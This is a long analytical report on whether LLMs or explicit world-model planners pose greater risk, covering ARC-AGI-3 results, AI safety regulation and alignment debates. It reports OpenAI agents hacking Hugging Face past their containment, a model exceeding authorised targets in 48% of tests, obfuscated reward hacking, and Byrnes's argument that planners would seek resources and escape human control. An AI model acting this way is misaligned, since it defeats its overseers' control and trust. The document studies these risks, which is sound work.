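A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the error grows with δ. If p is 0.8 and the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, the error bound is about 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one with half the best possible chance of success. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned a good model if it can pursue long goals. This does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a model from the choices of such an agent.

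In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents did not meet the theorem's conditions because they failed completely at some goals. The researchers still extracted a model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem concerns world models in LeCun's strict sense, because p describes what follows from an action. It supports the first step of the relocation claim, that dangerous agency needs a world model. But that world model may be implicit, so the theorem undermines any argument that LLMs are harmless because they lack an explicit one.

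The theorem does not prove that any LLM has a world model. Nobody has shown that an LLM meets its standard of competence, and its assumptions fit the real world badly. An agent on the internet sees a tiny part of the state of the world, and if it deletes the only copy of a file, it cannot return to the earlier state. The theorem also leaves open whether an agent uses its model to plan. A competent agent could still know very little about rare events, including disasters. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound for the perfect agent above is about 0.0045, over four times the probability itself.

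*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. It shows that a version of the result holds for agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. This is less of an advance than it sounds because, as Cifuentes points out, an agent that can't see the state can best pursue the goals in the proof by moving at random once it has placed its bet. It may even reach a goal without knowing it. If speed also mattered, the result might be false.

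The theorem is most useful for interpreting behaviour. If LLM agents turn out to achieve many long and varied goals, it will be very hard to argue that they have no model of what their actions do.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation has built a test that fits the objection closely. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. Each game has at least six levels, and the later levels require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

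People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with humans, so blind trial and error gets a very low score. In March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%.

The foundation later studied 160 recorded attempts by two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the most common problem was that the models noticed what an action did but could not turn this into a rule that helped them plan. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Within six actions, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another poured the paint, but it never combined the two. The models also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and played accordingly. In another game, Opus finished a level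 despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then failed the next level, where the mistake mattered.

The evidence for the objection is very strong. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a program with an explicit record of the states it had visited also did much better than the LLMs of 2025 on an early set of ARC-AGI-3 games.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to how the official test handled its memory. An agent that loses its reasoning between moves can hardly build up a model of its environment. OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history when that grew long, and its score tripled. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of the paint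 game, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. On an adapted setup that preserves its reasoning, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. While it played, it wrote a compact model of each game in a private shorthand, recording the parts' positions, the rules that governed them and the keys that moved them.

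A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, but again only on an adapted setup, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The adapted scores are more relevant to the objection, which is about whether these systems can form a model at all, not whether they can do so after losing their intermediate work. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on the standard setup and 98.4% on the adapted one, which suggests that it mainly lacked memory.

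Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating", because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models. He may well be right, but that would count against the relocation claim. If Astra succeeds because it builds symbolic world models, then the part LLMs were said to lack is already at OpenAI, the company best known for LLMs. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so a defender of the objection could reply that it isn't purely an LLM any more. That reply would preserve the claim about LLMs, but the danger would still be at the same company as before.

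Marcus also raises a more serious doubt, that nobody knows how robust the new ability is. The games are small and predictable, and each has a definite solution. Developers may also have trained their models on huge numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests. When Google's Gemini 3 took one of them, its reasoning used the test's numerical code for colours, which nobody had given it. Such training would make the scores a less impressive measure of general intelligence. But if a model practises on a million games and can then work out a new one in fewer moves than most people, it has still learned to model new environments of that sort, which it could not do if the objection were right.

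### Long plans and the Hugging Face incident

The games take people about 20 minutes at most, so they don't test long plans. On longer tasks, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes people tens of hours, and proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Neither is decisive, because players have written many guides to Pokémon and LeCun exempts mathematics from his objection. Transformer reports that LLMs can carry out many long and complicated tasks without supervision, but are often unreliable when a task has many steps. That unreliability is a weakness, but it is a matter of degree, and the objection implies something closer to inability.

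The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, is more direct evidence about danger. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer system requires trying something, learning from the response and choosing the next step accordingly. An agent that could only repeat what people had done in similar cases would probably not get far.

LeCun replied in his interview with Fortune that the agents had done what their operators asked and that people had designed the containment badly. Both points have some merit. If the agents were pursuing a task people had set, the incident is no evidence that LLMs form lasting goals of their own or would resist correction. And a badly designed sandbox takes less skill to escape than a good one, so the incident shows less ability than the headlines suggested.

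Neither point supports the objection that language models lack a world model. If the agents did what their operators asked, they were able to do it. The origin of an agent's goal also doesn't settle whether the agent is dangerous. The gripper on its rail, for example, went to the switch because that was a step toward a goal someone else had chosen.

OpenAI's own testing also casts doubt on the first half of the reply. After the incident, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its operators authorised. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. Much of what people fear from capable agents is that they will do what somebody asked by means that person had not authorised. The fall to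 0% is encouraging and suggests that training can change this behaviour, but the result comes from one test by the company that makes the model.

A better defence for LeCun is that his objection exempts code, and hacking is largely code. The incident therefore doesn't refute the objection, but only because the objection never covered this kind of danger.

### Language models trained as world models

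Developers have also begun to build the missing part out of LLMs. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, describe two examples. Meta's Code World Model learned from records of running programs and of commands typed into a terminal, together with their results. Qwen-AgentWorld, which appeared in June 2026, covers seven kinds of environment, from terminals to the windows and buttons of ordinary software. Both predict

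ôₜ₊₁ = M(o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

where each o is a text that describes what the agent observed, each a is an action such as a command, and M is the language model. An agent can submit a command that it has not yet carried out and read what would probably happen.

This is a world model in LeCun's strict sense, because its predictions depend on the action. It is also explicit, since an agent can consult it as a separate component. Yet it works by predicting text. In environments that consist of text, an LLM can therefore be a world model, so the choice between the two that the relocation claim relies on does not exist there.

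Developers use these models in two ways. An agent can check a planned action with the model before acting, or it can train inside the model, much as Dreamer does in its imagined version of Minecraft. Training inside the model is attractive because real software environments are expensive to set up and slow to reset, and an untrained agent can do damage in them.

The predictions are still unreliable. Imgrund and colleagues give the example of a script that clears out a project's old files. The script finds the folder by looking up a stored name that GitHub's build machines always provide. The model predicts a harmless tidy-up, which is what would happen if the name were there. But the name is missing on the agent's machine, so the script deletes part of the operating system. In another case, a model may correctly predict the result of a calculation but fail to predict that the computer would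 need more than an hour to finish it. Training cannot eliminate such errors, because it cannot supply every detail of a machine the model has never examined.

Agents that work on computers can often do without a learned predictor, because they can copy the system, try the command on the copy and look at the result. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model, which is often literally true for software. A predictor matters most where a trial is slow, expensive or impossible to undo.

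If hybrids of this kind became dangerous, the danger would arise largely in the laboratories that already worry people. Training a text-based world model requires a strong LLM and many records of what agents did and what happened next, and the LLM companies have the most of both. Google DeepMind has already connected Gemini to Genie 4. But smaller groups are close behind on some tests. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Faisal reports that the winning systems are open source and run without an internet connection. Such systems may spread the ability to model new environments well beyond the big companies, though by a different route from the one LeCun has in mind.

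### What remains of the objection

The objection is strongest for physical skill. Transformer's article reports that its writer had to log 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence in Florida and has driven for over 14 years since without an accident. LLMs have been trained on a vast amount of writing about driving, but they still cannot drive a car. People rarely write down the facts that matter in moving a body or a vehicle, such as how hard to press or how a load will shift. An agent also has no safe copy of a busy street on which to try things out. A learned world model should help most under these conditions, and V-JEPA 2's success with 62 hours of robot data is some evidence that it does.

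LLM-based systems can now sometimes learn from few examples. GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most people. But it did so after enormous training, and the developer fixes the model's weights before anyone uses it, so it keeps what it learns in a game only as notes and stored reasoning. A page of notes can hold the rules of a puzzle, but probably not the skill of driving. An agent that has to master a new trade over several months may therefore run into a limit that a 20-minute game does not reveal. Nobody has yet shown how serious that limit is, and the world-model programs have not overcome it either, since their published systems also stop learning once they are in use.

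Open-ended work is the hardest case to judge. Marcus expects Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have many problems elsewhere. He has often been right about a current model's weaknesses, but several of those he named have since disappeared. Running a company or a political campaign comes with no clear score and no way to undo mistakes, and success in ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence that a model could do either.

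These remaining weaknesses would limit what an LLM agent could do with a factory or an army of robots. They would limit an agent on computer networks much less, because it can easily test its actions there and most of the tools are text-based. Someone who accepts what is left of the objection should therefore still expect the first dangerous agents on computer networks to come from LLM laboratories, and expect the world-model programs to matter mainly for machines that act in the physical world.

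## Would an agent that plans with an explicit world model be easier or harder to keep safe?

Unlike an LLM agent, an agent from a world-model program will probably choose its actions by searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. This makes it easier to check, because people or software can examine the prediction and the cost before the agent acts. But such an agent doesn't learn human restraint by copying human behaviour, as LLMs partly do. Its developers have to put everything it should avoid into the cost function, and nobody knows how to do that for an agent that works in many settings and plans far ahead. An explicit world model therefore probably helps keep a narrow machine such as a warehouse robot safe, but the advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more general.

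### Guardrail objectives

LeCun says that agents built to his design would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers of LLMs train a finished network to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding requests that get past the training. LeCun would instead add guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms in the agent's cost function meant to rule out unsafe plans. In a kitchen robot, one might add a large penalty to any plan that involves swinging an arm while holding a knife near a person. A user's request could not remove the penalty, because the planner has to count it for every task. In his 2022 paper, LeCun insists that neither training nor outsiders should be able to alter the built-in costs, since otherwise the agent's behaviour might drift.

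The gripper on its rail can have a guardrail too. Suppose a fragile object sits in cell 2, between the gripper at cell 0 and its goal at cell 3. The planner looks three steps ahead, and a plan now costs its final distance from the goal plus a penalty w for each step spent in cell 2. The cheapest ways of ending in each cell cost:

| | End at cell 1 | End at cell 2 | End at cell 3 | Planner's choice |
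|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 10 | 2 | 11 | 10 | Stops at cell 1 |
| w = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Goes through |
| Model wrongly places the object in cell 5, any w | 2 | 1 | 0 | Goes through |

With w = 10 the guardrail works. With w = 1 the planner correctly predicts the damage but goes ahead anyway, because reaching the goal outweighs the penalty. If the model has the object in the wrong place, raising the penalty makes no difference, because the planner doesn't predict any damage.

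A penalty that works over a short horizon may also fail over a longer one. Suppose the planner adds up the distance at every step, as it did in the original example. Once the gripper is at cell 1, waiting there adds 2 to the total per step, while going through adds 1 + w altogether. With w = 10, the gripper waits if it plans five steps ahead and breaks the object if it plans six. An engineer could forbid cell 2 outright instead of penalizing it, but outside toy worlds almost every plan has some chance of breaking something. An absolute ban would leave the agent with almost nothing to do, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

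### Reading the plan before the agent acts

An engineer can tell these failures apart by examining the planner's calculation. If w was too low, the calculation includes the predicted damage and the penalty for it. If the model placed the object in cell 5, the engineer can find the mistake by comparing the predicted rail with the real one.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) bases its case for optimism on the fact that the agent takes an action because it predicts that the action will lead to a particular low-cost state, which gives people a definite reason to look for. Software could also reject any plan that passes through a catastrophic state before the agent starts to carry it out. LLM agents write out their reasoning too, but that reasoning may not be what drives their actions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* notes that monitoring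 written reasoning looked fragile after OpenAI's results on obfuscated reward hacking, where a model learns to cheat without admitting it in that reasoning.

The case for optimism depends on people being able to read the model's states, which is easy when the states are numbered cells. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed running an agent's plans forward in its world model and discarding any agent whose plans would kill large numbers of people. Byrnes asked the commenter to picture a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers. It is unclear how anyone could tell from such a list whether the plan would kill people.

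He added that a person consults and revises their world model perhaps five times a second. At that speed, an agent would consult and revise its model 144,000 times in an eight-hour day. If people inspected each step, the agent would be too slow to compete with one that nobody inspects. If software inspected the steps instead, somebody would still have to tell it what to look for.

Current models are much easier to read than the one Byrnes describes, as researchers showed by reading the walker's position out of LeWorldModel in the two-room task. But they knew in advance to look for position, and nobody has a similar readout for "the owner has been deceived". Inspectors also can't read what a model never stored, such as the robot arm that one JEPA encoder left out of its representation of the room.

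The 2022 post identifies LeCun's configurator as another weak point. Because the configurator adjusts all the other modules, developers may have to train the modules together, and a world model trained that way might begin to influence the agent's choices directly. The post concludes that safety work on these agents would resemble the testing of self-driving cars, where engineers understand the parts but have to keep testing the whole. It also cites a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each extra nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten. By that rule, going from 99% to 99.99% would cost a hundred times as much, and every developer of a powerful agent would have to pay that cost.

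### Byrnes's critique of the intrinsic cost

LeCun's paper describes only briefly the built-in costs that would make an agent pleasant to live with. LeCun suggests that a robot might be averse to "hunger" and "pain", drawn to new situations, and pleased by human company, praise and the joy of people nearby. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that an agent built on these suggestions would probably try to escape human control.

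His argument starts with drives unrelated to people. If a robot is averse to an empty battery and predicts that its owners might not recharge it, it has a reason to win them over or, better still, to arrange a power supply that doesn't require anyone's permission. A robot that is averse to pain and predicts that people might hurt it has similar reasons, as does a curious robot that predicts they might bore it. Deleting these drives wouldn't solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn, and having resources and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any ambitious aim, such as designing a better solar cell. The gripper's detour to the switch has the same structure, and it appeared only when the planner looked ten steps ahead.

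LeCun hopes that social drives would keep the robot's other drives in check. He doesn't say how a robot would recognise joy or pain, so Byrnes guesses. In Byrnes's version, paid workers watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are happy, whether somebody is praising it and whether anyone is in pain. Developers combine the ratings into one score, train a network to predict the score from video, freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

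One problem is that the network can give a terrible situation a perfect score. Byrnes imagines people strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip, thanking the robot for keeping it running. They are happy, grateful, in company and free of pain. The planner can also learn to produce inputs that the network scores too highly. If the network gives high scores to the sight of happy people, the robot may find that films of happy people also score well, and then that certain odd textures make a film score higher than any real scene. Freezing the network stops it from drifting, but also stops it from learning to correct these scores.

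The critic has a similar weakness. It learns to predict costs from situations the agent has been in, but a capable planner searches among situations nobody has been in. If the critic wrongly predicts a low cost for one of them, the search will tend to find it.

Byrnes is criticising his own reconstruction. LeCun may have a better method in mind, but he hasn't published one, even though he says the design will be safe. His most likely defence is that people would notice bad behaviour early and correct it. A commenter on the 2022 post infers from a 2019 online argument between LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that LeCun believes in safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly. This approach is reasonable for failures that are visible and reversible, but it works less well if the agent predicts the correction and plans around it.

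### When a planner exploits its model

The robot and its films are an example of model exploitation, which is a planner's tendency to pick actions whose results the world model or cost function wrongly scores as good. It doesn't require a clever or hostile agent. Suppose a planner compares 800 equally good plans, the number that V-JEPA 2-AC's planner samples at a time, and the model's estimate of each plan's cost is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are correct on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest one, which is on average about 3.2 too low. With only ten plans, it would be about 1.5 too low. Searching more plans therefore tends to select one whose cost the model underestimates by more. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

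Wang and colleagues describe how such a mistake does harm in their October 2026 survey of world-model safety. An error in the model's idea of the current state alters its predictions, which alter the estimated safety cost of each plan, which may alter the ranking of the plans and so the action. The result then enters the data the agent keeps learning from. The researchers call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant relation between plans, such as which of them ranks first. Moving the fragile object from cell 2 to cell 5 changes the gripper's choice when w = 10, but not when w = 1, because the gripper then goes through in either case. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety, since one small decision-critical error can matter more than thousands of other errors.

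The clearest measured case is Hu's planner. Even with the true physics, it failed in about half of its most distant cup and cliff trials, so it was exploiting its cost function, not its world model. The difference matters for defences because most of them address only one of these two kinds of exploitation.

MOPO, which Wang and colleagues list as a typical defence against bad predictions, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is unsure:

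adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty.

The agent then prefers plans that stay close to the model's training data. This is sensible, but it fails when a prediction is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low, and Wang and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates can get worse in unfamiliar conditions. It also doesn't correct a bad cost function. If the cost function doesn't penalize tipping the cup over, the agent may choose a plan that does so even when the model predicts that outcome with high confidence.

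SafeDreamer, their example of a defence at the planning stage, deals with costs. It adds a separate prediction of safety costs to the Dreamer method and gives the agent a budget. Training aims for a high value of

R − λ(C − b),

where R is the reward, C the safety cost and b the budget, and it raises λ for as long as the cost exceeds the budget. λ does the job of the gripper's w, except that nobody has to guess it. With a budget of zero, λ would climb past 2 and the gripper would stop at cell 1. SafeDreamer's developers report almost no safety costs on several tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots have to reach goals without touching hazards. But the simulator supplies the safety cost, and a household robot would need a learned judgement of harm, which brings back the problem of the kindness score.

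A runtime shield is a last resort, a separate monitor that blocks any command that breaks fixed rules. Wang and colleagues warn that a shield may prevent harm while leaving the underlying defect unnoticed. Their survey draws on 163 works but finds few that trace a failure from a wrong prediction to its consequence.

All of these systems are small. Safety-Gymnasium's robots cannot talk to anyone, copy themselves or notice that they are being tested. The results show that exploitation happens and that specific fixes can reduce particular forms of it, as Hu's direction-sensitive distance did for the cup. They provide little evidence about how a planner that models its own overseers would behave.

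One commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay is hopeful because an agent that exploits its own model fails at ordinary work, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix the problem. The commenter suggests that the fix may also make it possible to give the agent robust social goals. This is plausible if the fault is in the agent's predictions, but an agent with a faulty cost function may do its work very well while treating people badly.

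### Why LLMs are fairly mild

Byrnes argues that planners would be more dangerous than LLMs because they get their abilities from a different source. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he asks why an AI's output would ever be part of a competent plan, given that random output almost never would. For today's LLMs, he thinks the answer is nearly always that a person would have written something similar in similar circumstances. This is imitative learning, or gaining abilities by learning to reproduce what people wrote or did. The model also picks up the habits of those people, most of whom are not plotting against their readers. For a planner driven by reward, the answer is that the output serves a plan the agent favours because of its past and present rewards.

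He illustrates the claim with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network would produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability rises to 0.1% after learning from text, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so learning from text accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten. But most of that gain comes from learning to write grammatical mathematics at all, which has little to do with motives. The last few factors of ten might still determine whether a model cheats when it is stuck.

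A world model trained on video of people learns how people behave, but a planner that uses the model doesn't thereby acquire their manners. Byrnes explains this with the example of Ahmed, who is standing in a queue for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. This gives the observer a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream and can't safely push in. LeCun's planner is in the same position. Its world model may predict courtesy very accurately, but the planner uses that prediction like any other fact about its surroundings.

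Adam Marblestone, who told Transformer that LLMs start with something close to ordinary human values, gives a similar reason for worry in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Speaking partly for Byrnes, he says an agent needs far fewer drives to become intelligent than to acquire human-like ethics. Curiosity and some interest in others might be enough for intelligence. He therefore thinks it is probably possible to build very powerful planners that lack most human drives, which he calls a concern. If he is right, it was lucky that the first widely useful AI learned from human writing. *How hard a problem is alignment* also attributes its author's growing optimism mainly to properties of LLMs, although it estimates that only 10% to 20% of the work on alignment is done.

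Marblestone also thinks engineers might be able to write a better cost function if neuroscientists worked out which built-in signals make people care about each other. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he describes Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning part, which builds the world model, and a largely inborn part, which issues rewards. The inborn part can't contain a concept like "respected colleague", so the brain learns predictors that connect such concepts to simple built-in reactions such as shame. This broadly resembles LeCun's design, which has fixed costs and a trainable critic. Marblestone expects the neuroscience to need large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, and he warns that the result might not carry over to a superintelligence.

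### Byrnes's either-or

In his 2026 essay, Byrnes argues that staying with LLMs won't keep AI safe for long. He thinks LLMs will more likely go on getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond what people have already written, and somebody will eventually reach superintelligence by another method. If somebody does find a way to take LLMs far beyond human knowledge, he argues, their abilities will have to come from pursuing results. In both cases he expects a ruthless agent, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

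His reason is a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data. People in that position invented writing, science and industry. For LLMs to do the same, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so the test would have to be whether an idea works. After enough centuries, nearly everything in the system would come from that test rather than from the original human text.

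This argument matters to the relocation claim because it makes the explicit world model much less important. Byrnes distinguishes agents that learned their behaviour from people from those that found it by pursuing results. By this reasoning, an LLM trained heavily enough on results would be as dangerous as LeCun's planner, and a planner restricted to imitating people would be no more dangerous than an LLM.

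Commenters on the essay replied that reinforcement learning already shapes LLMs and that its share of training is growing. Byrnes's belief that reinforcement learning adds little rests partly on papers from 2025. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and GPT-5.6 Sol has proved a long-standing conjecture. These achievements fall far short of centuries of independent science, but they make it harder to believe that LLMs will stay close to human text.

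In Byrnes's schematic picture, training on results increases the share of a model's apparently nice behaviour that would turn treacherous given the chance. He cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. In OpenAI's test of unauthorised actions, however, the rate fell to 0% with Astra. This is evidence against a simple version of his view, but one test can't settle it, because a model that recognised the test and behaved well only while it lasted would also score 0%.

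Byrnes describes two results that would count against his theory. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model on results alone, with no human text, and the model turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's reasoning became unrecognisable in any language and the model still behaved well. Nobody has run the first test, though Astra's private shorthand for the games may be a small step towards the second.

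Another commenter expects developers to keep training a model's character throughout its life, so that its existing values shape what it learns, and gives this a better than even chance of producing "nice AIs". In the discussion of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a reader adds that human progress over millennia depends on each generation teaching the next, and that LLMs could do this too, with a million copies of one model gathering experience to train its successor. Byrnes replies to such proposals that something still has to select the lessons. That is true, but a process that selects for both success and good character is not obviously impossible. Something like it produced humans, who pursue results well enough to have built civilisation, and most of whom are not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and thinks a solution probably exists, so his claim is about what happens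 if developers don't find it.

Developers could also mix human data into planners, much as Dreamer 4's training keeps it close to human play. In the notation of the planner, the agent would minimise

C(plan) + β ln(1/p),

where p is the probability that a person would choose the plan and β sets the strength of the penalty. A plan that one person in a million would choose costs 13.8β more than one that everybody would choose. This discourages strapping people to beds, but it equally discourages a brilliant idea that no human has had. A company that wants more than human performance will be tempted to lower β, and the restraint disappears along with the limit. The method therefore looks most useful for robots that only have to do familiar jobs reliably, which is what most world-model companies are trying to sell.

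### Keeping the model and leaving out the goals

If the danger comes from the goals, one option is to build a system with a world model but no goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name Scientist AI, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. A Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference system that answers questions by weighing those theories and giving probabilities. Scientists could use it to choose experiments. Developers could use it as a guardrail for AI agents, by asking how likely a proposed action is to cause serious harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

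The main objection is that a system without goals is easy to turn into one with goals. If a short program repeatedly asks the Scientist AI which action would most probably make its owner rich, and then takes that action, the two together are an agent. Bengio's proposal can make the original system honest, but it can't prevent people from attaching such a program. Byrnes also argues that a world model without reward learning would achieve nothing very useful, because people become expert at anything, including pure mathematics, partly by learning from reward which approaches work. If he is right, a goalless system would be safe but unable to compete with agents.

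Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids some of this, since other agents would do the work and it would only judge them. But a planner that searches for plans the guardrail approves can end up exploiting the guardrail's errors, as it can with any other score. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful plan in a thousand. If an agent proposes 800 different harmful plans and the misses are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one gets through.

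In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, made a more demanding proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI. It also has a world model, but the model must be a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings that people can examine. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a proof, which anyone can check, that according to the world model the AI will stay within the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. For the gripper, the specification might be that it never enters cell 2, and checking all 27 three-step plans would prove whether a planner obeys it.

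In the interview with Patel, Marblestone describes the idea as a return to world models written in equations instead of neural activity, and says this might become practical if AI gets good enough at proofs. He says an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, could also prove extremely complicated things about software.

The main objection is that the proof covers only the model, which may be wrong about the world. A correct proof that the gripper avoids cell 2 is useless if the object is in cell 1. Engineers may be able to write a good enough model for a robot on a fenced factory floor, but nobody knows how to write equations for how a city's people would respond to an AI's actions. It is also hard to state what counts as safe. Marblestone notes that even engineers who build power grid software often can't formally state the security properties they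 want, and "don't harm people" is much less precise than those properties.

Dalrymple has become more optimistic and now puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution. His reasons have more to do with training. He thinks that training a model on written principles makes its thinking wiser, while training it on the verdicts of automatic checkers corrupts it. Byrnes would agree about the checkers. A planner that learns its objective from automatic scores would get only the kind of training that both distrust.

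## Would today's rules and tests detect danger in these programs?

If a world-model laboratory built a dangerous agent next year, probably nobody would find out through the laws on frontier AI. Those laws apply mainly to models trained with large amounts of computing power, and the published JEPAs use far too little. Product safety law covers robots and vehicles regardless of the computing power used to train them, but mostly once they reach the market. The available tests show whether a world model is accurate, but not whether an agent that plans with it is dangerous.

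### How the rules choose their targets

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators find it convenient because developers can calculate it in advance, and for LLMs it has been a rough guide to capability.

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among those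 risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

A model below 10²³ can still count as general-purpose if it is general enough, and the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models. But the guidelines don't define "significant generality" (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and they give weather models as an example of models that probably aren't general-purpose. A JEPA that predicts the movements of one type of robot arm seems more like a weather model than like ChatGPT, so it may not count as general-purpose either.

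California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model must also be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This definition doesn't mention language or video, so a robot controller could qualify. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

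New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, exempts academic research at the state's universities, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version also covered distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That could matter for LeCun's design, in which the agent trains quick policies to reproduce its planner's choices. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive framework by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

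### Where a JEPA falls

V-JEPA 2 makes a good test case because Assran and colleagues reported its size (a billion parameters) and its training data (over a million hours of video). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which here is a small patch of video. Suppose the encoder looks at four frames per second, each 256 pixels square, and treats each 16-by-16-pixel square across two successive frames as one token. Each frame contains 256 squares, so a second of video gives 4 × 256 / 2 = 512 tokens, and a million hours (3.6 × 10⁹ seconds) gives 1.8 × 10¹² tokens. One pass through the video then takes about

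6 × 10⁹ × 1.8 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²² operations.

The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because training hides part of each clip, runs a second copy of the encoder and may repeat some clips. So V-JEPA 2 might come close to the lowest threshold, but not the others.

Odyssey-3, a large video simulator, has 14 billion parameters, so training it takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. The last column of the table shows how many hours of video a model of that size could train on before reaching each threshold, if it used as many tokens per hour of video as in the V-JEPA 2 estimate. A simulator that has to generate sharp images probably needs more tokens per hour, so it would reach each threshold with less video.

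| Rule | Threshold | V-JEPA 2 (estimate) | Video needed by a 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 9 times too small | 650,000 hours |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 900 times too small | 65 million hours |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 9,000 times too small | 650 million hours |

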